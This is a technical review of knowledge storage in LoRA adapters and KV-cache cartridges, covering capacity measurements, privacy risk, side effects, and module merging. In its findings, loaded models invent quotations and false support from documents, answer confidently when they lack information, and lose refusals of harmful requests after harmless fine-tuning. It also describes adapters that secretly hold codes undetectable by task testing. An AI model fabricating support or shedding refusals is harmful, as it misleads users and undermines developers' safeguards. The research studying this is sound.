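Adapters preserve details less reliably than topics. With an adapter made from a recipe for cacio e pepe, the model correctly named the cheese as Pecorino Romano. With an adapter halfway between that recipe and one for Japanese udon noodles, it described udon in a creamy sauce made with Parmesan instead of Pecorino and with heavy cream, which neither recipe contained. The base model evidently fills gaps from its existing knowledge. Mansuri and colleagues also assume that an adapter represents its document faithfully, so their work shows that topics can be recovered, but not that exact figures can.

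SHINE provides some evidence about exact wording, because its first training stage rewards reproducing the text. Partway through that stage, its perplexity on held-out texts was 1.32, roughly equivalent to choosing between 1.3 equally likely tokens at each step. But perplexity is measured with the correct preceding text supplied at every step, so a copy the model generated on its own could drift much further from the original.

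## How much information a module can hold

Researchers measure how much a module can hold by training it on random tokens and counting the bits it stores. Tests on ordinary text don't give a firm figure, because the base model can already predict much of what such text contains. A module's size is also a poor guide to how much knowledge training can put into it, even though a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 200 times as much space as the plain text of an annual report.

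### Counting bits with random tokens

An encoder can use a language model's predictions to compress text. It needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text to which the model assigns probability *p*. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/2,048 takes 11. As the model learns a text, *p* rises and the code gets shorter.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used this to measure storage. Its training sequences consist of tokens drawn at random with equal probability, so a model can predict a sequence better than chance only if it has stored that sequence. Tan and colleagues applied the method to adapters, using sequences of 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 choices. Since 2,048 is $2^{11}$, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704. The number of bits stored about a sequence *x* is

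$$m(x)=\max\big(0,\;704-(-\log_2 p(x))\big)$$

If the trained model can encode a 704-bit sequence in 100 bits, the adapter has stored the other 604. For sequences left out of training, the measured storage stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence, as expected.

Adapters start at a disadvantage on this test. Qwen2.5-0.5B is trained to predict language, so it needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, 364 more than uniform guessing. An adapter must eliminate those 364 bits before any further reduction counts as stored information.

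Tan and colleagues measured an adapter's capacity by training it on larger and larger sets of sequences until the number of bits it stored stopped rising. One rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences and 653,000 bits from 8,192, an increase of only 5% for four times as much material.

### Bits per parameter

Most of their measurements used a small model with 2.2 million parameters, which made very long training affordable. Each training step covered 512 sequences:

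| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on the MLP, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
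| Prompt tuning, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The whole-model figure is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that *How much do language models memorize?* reports for models trained from scratch at 32-bit precision. The MLP adapter stored 51% more per parameter than the attention adapter, a smaller gap than the fourfold difference on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that whole models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They counted only facts, such as the capital of the USA, that the model could produce flexibly on request. This is a stricter requirement than making a sequence more probable, which may be why their figure is lower.

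Tan and colleagues trained adapters on larger models for much less time. Rank-1 adapters on all matrices stored 2.53 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both figures were still rising when training ended. If adapters for Llama-3.1-8B also store 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter can hold about 84 million bits, or 10 MB.

This kind of storage requires little from the base model. Tan and colleagues attached the rank-16 adapter to a model with random, untrained weights, and at first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the untrained output layer couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%. Once they added a single trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on the pretrained model with the same addition. An untrained model can't answer questions, so a high bit count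 doesn't guarantee that a model can use what its adapter holds.

### How many facts fit

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured capacity in facts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices, with about 1.8 million parameters. They trained it on questions about 1 to 3,000 facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Before training, the model had never answered questions about these facts correctly.

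After ten passes through the data, the model had learned all the new facts in a set of 500 and 98% of those in a set of 3,000. Adding ten rewordings of each question raised the share for the larger set to 99%. When the researchers mixed in ten familiar facts for every new one to limit harm to the model's other abilities, the share of new facts learned fell to 48%. They attribute this drop to slower learning rather than lack of room. A rough calculation supports this explanation. At a generous estimate of 100 bits per answer, 3,000 answers take up 300,000 bits, less than a tenth of what the adapter could store at 2 bits per parameter.

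Telephone numbers are harder to store, and in tests by Back and colleagues, adapters began to fail on them well before they should have been full. A typical entry asks for Jane Doe's phone number, and only an exact match with the ten-digit answer counts as correct. Each entry takes at least about 20 tokens, so the largest set, at 20,000 tokens, held no more than about 1,000 numbers. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits, so the whole set contained at most about 33,000 bits, while even the smallest adapters, at rank 2, had over 5 million parameters.

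Training length probably explains much of the shortfall. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples each, enough for 12 passes through 1,000 numbers. The rank-16 adapter in the table above made about 32,000 passes through its 4,096 random sequences.

But Pletenev and colleagues needed only ten passes, so the kind of fact must matter too. A model that has to name someone's birthplace has already learned the names of many cities, whereas nothing it has learned helps it predict the digits of an invented phone number. The grading was also more lenient, since an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in it. The figures in an annual report are more like phone numbers than birthplaces, although a model can at least estimate the rough size of a company's revenue.

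Back and colleagues also tried adapting only half of Llama's 32 layers. Adapters on the first 16 layers generally held more information than adapters on the last 16, and on false statements they sometimes did better than adapters on all 32. But some of these partial adapters failed to train on phone numbers at low rank, so the researchers adapted every layer in their main experiments.

### Rank and storage per parameter

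A higher rank lets an adapter store more in total, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets each parameter store more. Tan and colleagues measured an increase from 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. Back and colleagues found that efficiency peaked at about rank 4 and then fell, which they take as a reason to try several small adapters instead of one large one.

Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) also concludes that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, learns less per parameter as adapters grow. Engram, a company that trains models for individual users and updates them when their information changes, has to choose a rank for each new dataset. It counts the bits needed to encode the dataset under the base model, then picks the smallest adapter that can store that many. It measures how many bits each rank can store by training adapters on artificial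 datasets of known size. In one example, a rank-6 adapter on the MLP stored 6.67 KB of a 6.75 KB dataset after about 4,000 steps. Engram reports that this method also predicts the rank needed for real datasets.

Differences between the experiments account for at least part of the disagreement. Back and colleagues define efficiency as

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{T_{\max}}{N_{\text{params}}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the largest set, in tokens, on which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. Their sets ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, so $T_{\max}$ could grow at most 20-fold. Going from rank 4 to rank 1,024 multiplies the number of parameters by 256. Efficiency therefore had to fall by a factor of at least 12.8 between those ranks, no matter how much the larger adapters could really hold.

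The rise that Tan and colleagues observed may be partly due to training speed. After 16,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter stored 71% more per parameter than the rank-1 adapter. After 256,000 steps, the difference had fallen to 42%, and the rank-1 adapter was still improving faster. They tested no ranks above 16, so their results don't show what happens at ranks in the hundreds.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some decline at high ranks. For any invertible matrix *M* with *r* rows and columns,

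$$(BM)(M^{-1}A)=BA$$

so many different pairs of matrices make exactly the same correction, and $r^2$ of an adapter's parameters are redundant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this wastes 0.2% of the parameters at rank 16 and 12.5% at rank 1,024. The effect is real but far too small to explain a steep fall.

Two other works measure loss (how badly the model predicts a text) instead of stored bits. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) trained adapters for 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on phone books and on long texts with a varying share of random tokens. The average reduction in loss followed a power law, growing with rank and shrinking with the length of the text. Loss can't fall below zero, so once an adapter has learned a text, a higher rank can't reduce loss further, even if the adapter could store more.

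*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that raising the rank above about 64 brought little further benefit on two real datasets. Rank 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in three of four cases and raised it slightly in the fourth. The experiments kept α at 32, so the factor γ shrank from 4 at rank 8 to 0.25 at rank 128. The learning rate wasn't raised to compensate, so the larger adapters' updates may have been too small. The loss was also measured on examples outside the training set, where memorised details help little.

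*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) challenges Engram's rule more strongly. It compresses finished adapters to find the smallest file that keeps a fixed share of the improvement on new examples. More distinct training content required larger files, but the length of the dataset's description did not determine file size. The same datasets also required quite different file sizes on different base models, and sometimes their order by size changed.

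The two findings can both be true, because Engram measures what it takes to fit the training data itself. That measure is more relevant to someone who needs exact figures from a document. Still, the right rank for one base model may not carry over to another.

The dispute matters little in practice for a single annual report, because even a low-rank adapter has more than enough capacity to hold it. Longer training and better coverage of the figures are likely to help more than a higher rank.

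### Cartridges at different lengths

For cartridges, the most useful evidence is how accuracy changes with the compression ratio. Hardalov and colleagues trained cartridges of several lengths for every document in five collections, using Qwen3-8B, and always loaded the right one:

| Compression ratio | Patient records (LongHealth) | Stories and articles (QuALITY) | Research papers (QASPER) | Company reports with tables (FinQA) | IBM support notes (TechQA) |
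|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 (ratio 3) | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 54.1 | 50.7 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| 50 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 53.1 | 30.2 | 74.6 |
| 100 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 23.0 | 74.7 |
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 |

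(The columns use different scoring methods, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

Accuracy on patient records fell by less than 4 points as the ratio rose from 2 to 100, while accuracy on company reports fell by almost 40. Accuracy on patient records had already fallen by more than 6 points at a ratio of 2, so most of the total loss on those records has little to do with the cartridge's length.

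Hardalov and colleagues attribute the differences to the content of the texts and the questions asked about them. Many of the stories and papers were probably in the base model's training data, which leaves less for a cartridge to store. Questions about the support notes require finding a solution in the text, without further reasoning.

Tables have neither advantage. Net sales in 2014 give only a rough idea of net sales in 2015, and the cartridge must also tie each figure to the right row and year. Answering the question then requires a calculation, which fails if any input is wrong. If the model recalls each figure correctly 70% of the time, it gets both inputs to a growth rate right only about 49% of the time.

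At a ratio of 100, the short company-report excerpts also got only about 10 cache entries on average, compared with about 117 for a patient record. But the support notes got only about 15 and lost nothing, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The bottleneck is probably in reading the information out, rather than in a shortage of trainable numbers. On Qwen3-8B, ten cache entries contain about 740,000 numbers, while a 1,000-token excerpt would hold only 11,000 bits even if it were as unpredictable as random tokens. But with ten entries, the cartridge's contribution to each attention head is always a weighted average of the same ten values. To tell dozens of figures apart, the model has to mix those values in exactly the right proportions for each question.

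### Why prompt tuning stores so little

The 0.19 bits per parameter for prompt tuning look odd next to these results, because prompt tuning, like a cartridge, places trained vectors before the user's text. In the test by Tan and colleagues, 190 such vectors stored about 7,000 bits, or the content of ten random sequences. A LoRA adapter of similar size stored 16 times as much.

Cartridge training differs from prompt tuning mainly in that it trains each layer's keys and values separately. Prompt tuning trains only the input vectors, and the frozen model computes every layer's keys and values from them. On Llama-3.1-8B, each position has 65,536 trainable numbers in a cartridge, compared with 4,096 in prompt tuning.

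The result may also understate how well prompt tuning can work. Tan and colleagues ran it only once, at the learning rate they used for LoRA, and Li and Liang had found that trained prefixes are very sensitive to this setting. Tan and colleagues also cite a proof that a prompt can in principle make a suitable transformer recall a set of sequences, even if the prompt's length grows only roughly with the square root of the total number of tokens. Ordinary training may just be bad at finding such prompts.

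Cartridges might answer questions about a document well even if they stored no more than 0.19 bits per number. At that rate, the 134 million numbers in a 2,048-entry cartridge for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 25 million bits, many times what AMD's annual report requires. Good answers therefore don't show that a cartridge stores information efficiently.

### What a shared adapter can reveal

People share adapters online with others who use the same base model. The training data may be clinical notes, customer conversations or private code that its owner would never publish. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has room for about three million random eight-digit numbers.

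Adapters that perform equally well can hold different amounts of information specific to their training examples. Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on three-digit addition, some with supervised training and some with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%. They then compared how well each adapter predicted the 2,000 answers it had trained on and 2,000 it had not, correcting for any difference in difficulty between the sets. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits of information specific to the training examples, and reinforcement learning had stored about 57.

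The contrast was sharper with secret codes, which supervised training stored and reinforcement learning did not. The researchers hid the codes in a task that asked the model to read a field from an invented personnel record. Each ordinary question came with the record that contained its answer. A secret question, such as "What is the code of user80400?", came with no record, and the code appeared only as the training answer. After training with either method, the model answered every ordinary test question correctly, so a buyer who tested only the advertised task could not have told which adapter contained the codes.

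The amount a module stores about a secret determines the odds of guessing it. A blind guess at an eight-digit number has a one in 100 million chance of being right. When the number appeared once in the supervised training set, the odds improved to about one in 4 million, which is still harmless. When the number appeared 16 times, the odds were about one in six.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee privacy either. It stored some information about the addition problems because the model often produced the right answers by itself and was rewarded for them. It is safest for facts the model would almost never guess, such as long identification numbers.

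These figures describe what an adapter holds, and an attacker may not be able to extract all of it. The eight-digit odds, for instance, assume the attacker knows which question to ask. But a module made from a document is trained to answer questions about it, so extraction may take no special skill. This is not a problem for AMD's report, which is public. For confidential documents, Hardalov and colleagues recommend giving cartridges the same access controls as the originals, and warn that sensitive details are harder to find and remove in a cartridge than in text.

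## Effects on questions that have nothing to do with the stored knowledge

An analyst who has loaded a module for AMD's annual report may also ask the model to explain a law or draft an email. The module still affects every token of the reply, even though the base model's weights are unchanged. An adapter adds its correction for every input, and a cartridge always receives some of the attention.

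Eyuboglu and colleagues measured this with adapters and cartridges of about equal memory, trained on the same kind of self-study conversations. At about 0.6 GB, the cartridge beat the adapter by 4.5 chrF points on Kalamang translation. The gap was wider on MMLU, whose general-knowledge questions have nothing to do with the documents:

| Module | MMLU, smallest size | MMLU, largest size |
|---|---|---|
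| LoRA adapter | 54.7% (0.15 GB) | 45.3% (1.06 GB) |
| Cartridge | 54.7% (0.15 GB) | 54.3% (0.96 GB) |

Large adapters also did worse on questions about their own documents. On the patient records, the best adapter took 0.26 GB and scored 47.3%, while a 0.96 GB adapter scored 41.3%. The best cartridge scored 55.6%. The researchers suspect that this drop is connected to the one on MMLU, since the multiple-choice questions about patients look quite unlike self-study conversations. They could not explain why cartridges lost so much less accuracy on MMLU.

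The comparison is only limited evidence against adapters of ordinary size. The largest adapter tested had rank 1,632, and if memory grows in proportion to rank, the smallest had a rank of about 230, compared with the usual 8 to 64. The starting point is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix has LoRA's accuracy falling from 60.0% rather than 54.7%. The 60.0% could be the score of the smallest adapter or of the model with no module. Either way, it is higher than the scores given for cartridges, so cartridges may have lowered accuracy by about 5 points at every size.

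Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general knowledge. Cartridges lowered performance by 6% overall and by 13% on coding, while LoRA adapters caused no comparable loss. Lower LoRA ranks probably explain part of the difference, and Eyuboglu and colleagues' use of Llama models may explain some of the rest.

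### Testing cartridges on unrelated questions

Laguna and colleagues tested the side effects of cartridges much more widely in September 2026. They set two requirements for a cartridge *C* made from a document *x*:

$$R^{+}=\mathbb{E}_{q\in Q^{+}}\,\mathfrak{D}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid C,q)\big),\qquad R^{-}=\mathbb{E}_{q\in Q^{-}}\,\mathfrak{D}\big(p(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid C,q)\big)$$

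Here $Q^{+}$ contains questions about the document, $Q^{-}$ contains all other questions, and 𝔇 measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The model should answer questions about the document as if the full text were in its prompt, and all other questions as if it had no document. An ideal cartridge would bring both values of 𝔇 to zero. Even the full text in the prompt distracts a model somewhat, so the researchers ask that a cartridge at least not disturb unrelated answers much more than the text does.

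They estimated both requirements from test scores. For $R^{+}$ they used questions about patient records, research papers, the Kalamang book and 20 stories and articles. For $R^{-}$ they loaded the same cartridges and gave the model three kinds of test:

- 1,500 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, 100 from a shortened MMLU and 1,400 from the harder MMLU-Pro;
- 541 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a reply meets formal requirements such as containing no commas;
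- a check of the model's explanations for its multiple-choice answers, in which a judge model looked for invented quotations from the document and for claims that the document supplied the answer.

The judge model's verdict did not depend on whether the answer was right, and it did not count an explanation that only mentioned the document or called it irrelevant. Two other judge models ranked the methods in the same order.

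With Qwen3-4B models, cartridges changed answers to unrelated questions more than the full document did. The model scored lower on general knowledge and instruction-following, and more often invented support from the document. Methods that delete cache entries retain less of a long document, but they left unrelated answers close to those the model gave with no document. Attention Matching, which keeps some of the original keys, fell in between. Cartridges also lowered the general-knowledge and instruction-following scores of Gemma-4-E4B, which has a different attention design.

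A larger cartridge did not reliably reduce the damage and made it worse on some tests. Training for longer didn't help either. Cartridges for the short stories and articles caused the same problems, although simple deletion could match or beat them on questions about texts that short. An operator with a short document may therefore have little reason to accept the side effects.

Two replies illustrate what the judge model checked for. When asked to choose the Dalai Lama's year of birth with the patient records loaded, Qwen3-4B quoted a made-up record of a patient born in 1949. The record included the claim that the Dalai Lama was born in 1955 (the correct answer was 1935). With the research papers loaded, the model answered a question on superconductivity correctly but cited as its source a sentence that none of the papers contained.

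When asked for a short biography of "John Doe", the model described a man with pancreatic cancer. The reply passed IFEval because it began with the name, contained no commas and had the required formatting. The instruction-following scores therefore don't measure all of the damage.

### Answering when the document has no answer

A model with a cartridge may also fail to say that it lacks the information to answer a question, and this failure is harder for a user to notice. Laguna and colleagues loaded the patient records or the research papers and asked 50 questions about other documents of the same kind. The prompt didn't mention the option of declining to answer. With the full text, no text or a cache shortened by deletion, the model answered 36–98% of the questions by saying it lacked the information, compared with at most 10% with a cartridge.

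Even where a cartridge and a deletion method got about equally many of these questions right, the model with the cartridge declined far less often, so better knowledge doesn't explain the difference. If cartridges for company filings behave the same way, an analyst who loads AMD's report and asks for Intel's revenue will probably get a confident figure instead of a warning that the report doesn't contain it.

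### Why the training loss allows it

Self-study trains a cartridge only on conversations about its document, so the loss pushes down $R^{+}$ but has no term for $R^{-}$. Because training never includes unrelated queries, keys that attract attention from every query can give the same training loss as keys that attract it only from relevant ones. A document's real cache has an advantage here because the base model computed its keys, and attention can largely ignore them when a question is unrelated to the text.

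The failure to decline probably has the same cause. In self-study, the model writes each question with the relevant chunk in its prompt, so the training data contains few questions that the document cannot answer.

Measurements during training support this account. As ordinary self-study went on, the cartridge got better at held-out conversations about the document and worse at held-out general ones. The researchers also tested whether token positions caused the interference. A question comes directly after a short cartridge, but it would come about 100,000 positions later after the full text. Moving the question to the later position reduced the interference but also removed most of the cartridge's benefit on questions about the document.

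The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model to use the document only when it is relevant and otherwise to rely on its general knowledge. When Laguna and colleagues tried this, the model invented support less often in some tests, but its other scores did not reliably improve.

### Mixing in general data

A better remedy is to add the missing loss term by mixing ordinary requests and replies with the self-study conversations during training. The software takes these from Dolci, a public instruction dataset. The teacher for the self-study conversations is still the model with a chunk of the document in its prompt, but for the Dolci examples it is the base model with no document or cartridge. Any change the cartridge makes to a general answer therefore raises the loss.

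The operator chooses γ, the share of training tokens that come from general replies. (Only the tokens of the replies count, not those of the requests.) For *S* tokens of self-study replies, this takes

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,S$$

tokens of general ones. At γ = 5%, a million tokens of replies about the document need only about 53,000 tokens of other material.

Making even 1% of the training data general clearly improved general knowledge and instruction-following and reduced invented support. Shares of 5–10% generally brought scores closer to those of the model with no document, with little or no loss on questions about the document. Very large shares reduced accuracy on the document, and a cartridge trained only on general data did not learn it. The researchers settled on 5%.

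Mixing general data into the training adds almost no overhead. The compared versions all had the same number of training steps, so the improvement didn't come from extra training, and the finished cartridge is no larger or slower. But the operator has to choose mixing before training, and some interference can remain on kinds of request that the general data hardly covers.

### Unloading the cartridge when it is irrelevant

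The other remedy works on a finished cartridge. A router, a small program that examines each question first, decides whether to load the cartridge at all:

1. Before any user arrives, the base model processes up to 2,000 of the self-study questions without the cartridge. The software averages each question's token vectors at layer 18 and stores most of the results as a reference set.
2. For a new question, it computes the same kind of average and finds the ten stored questions that are most similar.
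3. If the mean similarity to those ten reaches a threshold, the model answers with the cartridge. Otherwise it answers without it.

The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of held-out general requests would pass it by mistake. The router accepted over 90% of the test questions about the document and rejected over 90% of the others. This brought accuracy on unrelated questions close to that of the model with no document.

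The base model must process an accepted question twice, once for the router and once with the cartridge loaded. That adds little delay for a short question with a long reply. A router that used a small separate text-encoding model did nearly as well as one that used the base model's own vectors, and it avoids the second pass.

Routing errors matter more than the delay. If the router wrongly rejects a relevant question, the model answers without access to the document, and the threshold does not limit how often this happens. The router can also only load the cartridge or leave it out, but a question about how AMD's growth compares with that of the whole economy needs knowledge from both the report and the base model. A question about Intel's revenue resembles the stored questions about AMD's, so the router would probably load the cartridge for it, and the model might then invent a figure.

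Both remedies kept their benefits in three-turn conversations that switched between the document and other subjects. The router made a new decision at each turn, which required rerunning the prefill. Laguna and colleagues suggest combining the remedies but have not tested this. For an annual report that analysts will use for a year, mixing in 5% of general data is an easy choice, and a router could be added later if problems remain.

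### What a small adapter can do to other answers

Pletenev and colleagues found side effects with adapters of the lowest possible rank. Besides checking how many facts their rank-1 adapters learned, they ran MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The TruthfulQA scores below are for choosing the single true answer:

| New facts in the adapter | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
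|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 57.9% | 29.4% |

Adapters trained on ten facts hurt MMLU performance more than adapters trained on a hundred, so the damage doesn't grow steadily with the number of facts. The ten-fact adapters gave the answer "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, and the number of different answers fell by half. With so few examples, ten passes through the data amount to only about ten training steps. That may have been enough to push the model towards a few answers, but not to teach it which questions they belonged to.

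The adapters also made the model decline fewer questions. Llama-3.1-8B originally declined to answer 3,189 test questions, about 15% of the total, typically because it could not find or verify the information. After training on a single fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. Cartridges also fail to indicate when a document has no answer. The cause may be similar, since every training example supplied an answer.

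Many of the lost facts were of the same kind as the new ones. In one run with 500 new facts and 500 familiar ones, the model went from always answering correctly to never doing so on 802 facts. About four fifths of these had the same type of subject or answer as the training facts, and in 23% of cases the model gave one of the newly learned answers instead. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern with their invented cities.

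Extra training data improved MMLU scores only when the amount was small. When an adapter was trained on 3,000 new facts, adding one fact the model already knew for each new one raised the score from 57.9% to 62.3%, but adding ten for each lowered it to 55.4%. Adding ten rewordings of each question gave the best recall of the new facts but the lowest MMLU score, 44.1%.

These adapters learned from bare questions and very short answers, at a high learning rate. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues trained theirs by distillation on full replies and did not see such losses, even though their adapters had much higher ranks. How an adapter is trained therefore seems to matter more than its size, at least within the usual range of ranks.

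### Errors that spread from an updated fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied which existing facts a model gets wrong after an adapter changes another one. They built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They then used LoRA to teach a model something false, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. Each training set also included 500 questions on distant facts and other subjects, to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

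Afterwards, four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters were asked questions they had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away. In roughly 139,000 tests, about 36% of the answers became wrong. Similar names explain few of these errors. Nearly identical names raised the error rate to 64%, but they made up less than 1% of the tests.

Popular facts, meaning those whose answer (such as a large country or city) is also the answer to many other facts, went wrong more often in all four models. Changing a popular fact also tended to damage more of the other facts, although this was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal pathways with other knowledge.

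That would explain why protecting them helps. The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the adapter changes the model's output probabilities on a small set of popular facts. On Qwen3.5-9B, this gave the following error rates:

| Facts protected | One link away | Five links away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Random | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
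| Rare | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Protecting as few as five facts helped. But even with the remedy, the model lost about two thirds of the facts tested, far too many for practical use.

The errors also decline so slowly with distance that they may come from general damage to the model rather than from errors spreading along links. Zhang and colleagues found further signs of general damage when they taught 100 false facts together to Qwen3.5-9B and asked it questions that had no person, place or thing in common with those facts. Without protection, 89.9% of the previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 72.1% when the training protected popular facts. Some of these errors may be changes in phrasing, because scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer.

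An annual report should be less harmful than these updates, because most of its figures are new to the model and don't contradict what it has learned. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that replacing known facts damaged general abilities more than adding unknown ones. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning on most of its tests. *MedKIT* (2026) compared ways of adding medical knowledge. Methods that directly edit a model's parameters often disturbed neighbouring facts, while continued training disturbed them mildly. Retrieval left them stable because it doesn't modify the model.

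### Refusals of harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse certain harmful requests, and an adapter can weaken this behaviour even when trained on harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, although training on harmful material did more damage. Models trained with the paper's own method, which is designed to preserve refusals, kept much more of their original safety and still did well at mathematics.

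Checking the training data for harmful content is therefore not enough. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, conclude that the risk also depends on which of the model's behaviours the training changes. Training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, however. In one test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before ordinary LoRA training on harmless data and 95% afterwards.

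These experiments did not use adapters made to store a document, and Laguna and colleagues did not test refusals with cartridges. Safety results for the base model don't carry over to a model with a module attached, so an operator should repeat the refusal tests with the module loaded before giving users access.

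## Using several modules at once

An analyst who compares AMD's growth with Pepsi's needs figures from two annual reports. If each report has its own module, the software has to load both to answer one question. With hundreds of reports, it also has to choose which modules to load. Modules that were trained separately usually interfere with one another, and performance drops further as more are loaded. Training cartridges together and loading only a few modules at a time have worked best so far.

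### Adding adapters together

Every attached adapter adds its own correction to the weight matrix. With *N* adapters, the model computes as if the matrix were

$$W'=W+\gamma\sum_{n=1}^{N}B_nA_n$$

Software can compute the outputs of *N* rank-*r* adapters separately and add them, or it can concatenate the adapters' matrices into one adapter of rank *Nr*, as Doc-to-LoRA does for the chunks of a long document. Both methods give exactly the same sum.

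Adding several LoRA adapters together tends to change the model too much. Each adapter was trained to work alone, so it contains every change the model needs to answer questions about its document. Some of these changes, such as a tendency to give short answers, have little to do with the document, and adding three adapters applies them three times.

How large the sum gets depends on how similar the corrections are. If all *N* have the same size and every pair has cosine similarity *c* (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions), the sum is

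$$\sqrt{N+N(N-1)\,c}$$

times as large as a single correction. Ten unrelated corrections add up to 3.2 times the size of one, and ten identical ones to 10 times.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *Latent Merger* for adapters made from SQuAD passages. Adapters trained in the ordinary way were almost unrelated, with average similarities between 0.001 and 0.025. Adapters from a hypernetwork were more similar, averaging 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 for SHINE. By the formula, ten SHINE adapters therefore add up to about 9.5 times the size of one. A single SHINE adapter is also about 25 to 34 times as large as an ordinary adapter for the same base model, which makes adding several especially risky.

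### Averaging, TIES and DARE

As an invented example, suppose that adapters for three annual reports change four weights of a matrix by these amounts:

| Weight | AMD | Pepsi | Boeing | Sum | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

All three adapters change weight 1 by 6, so adding them changes it by 18. Averaging them brings the change back to 6, but also shrinks changes that only one adapter makes. For example, the AMD adapter's change to weight 2 drops from 5 to 1. If the model's output of AMD's revenue figure depends on that change, the model may no longer produce the figure.

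TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) is meant to avoid this dilution. It first sets each adapter's smallest changes to zero (in the table, all but the two largest). For every weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the remaining changes that have this sign. At weight 2, AMD's 5 outweighs Pepsi's −2, so the merged adapter keeps AMD's full change of 5 and drops Pepsi's.

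DARE (drop and rescale) sets a random share *p* of an adapter's weight changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which leaves the expected total unchanged. With *p* = 0.5, a change of 5 becomes either 0 or 10 before the software averages the adapters.

There is a complication in how software computes the average. A common method averages the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately. For two adapters this gives

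$$\tfrac14(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

Each adapter's own correction keeps only a quarter of its strength, and the last two terms pair matrices that were not trained together. Multiplying every matrix by $1/\sqrt N$ before stacking avoids both problems. Each product is then divided by *N*, so the sum is the average of the corrections. However, the stacked adapter has rank *Nr* and takes as much memory as the *N* separate adapters.

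### Many small adapters or one large one

Back and colleagues tested whether several small adapters can store more information than one large adapter. They trained one rank-32 adapter on an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens, and eight rank-4 adapters on an eighth of the phone book each. Together, the small adapters had as many parameters as the large one. When the correct adapter was always loaded (oracle selection), the small adapters stayed accurate. The large adapter learned the phone book poorly, and the base model also did badly with the whole phone book in its prompt.

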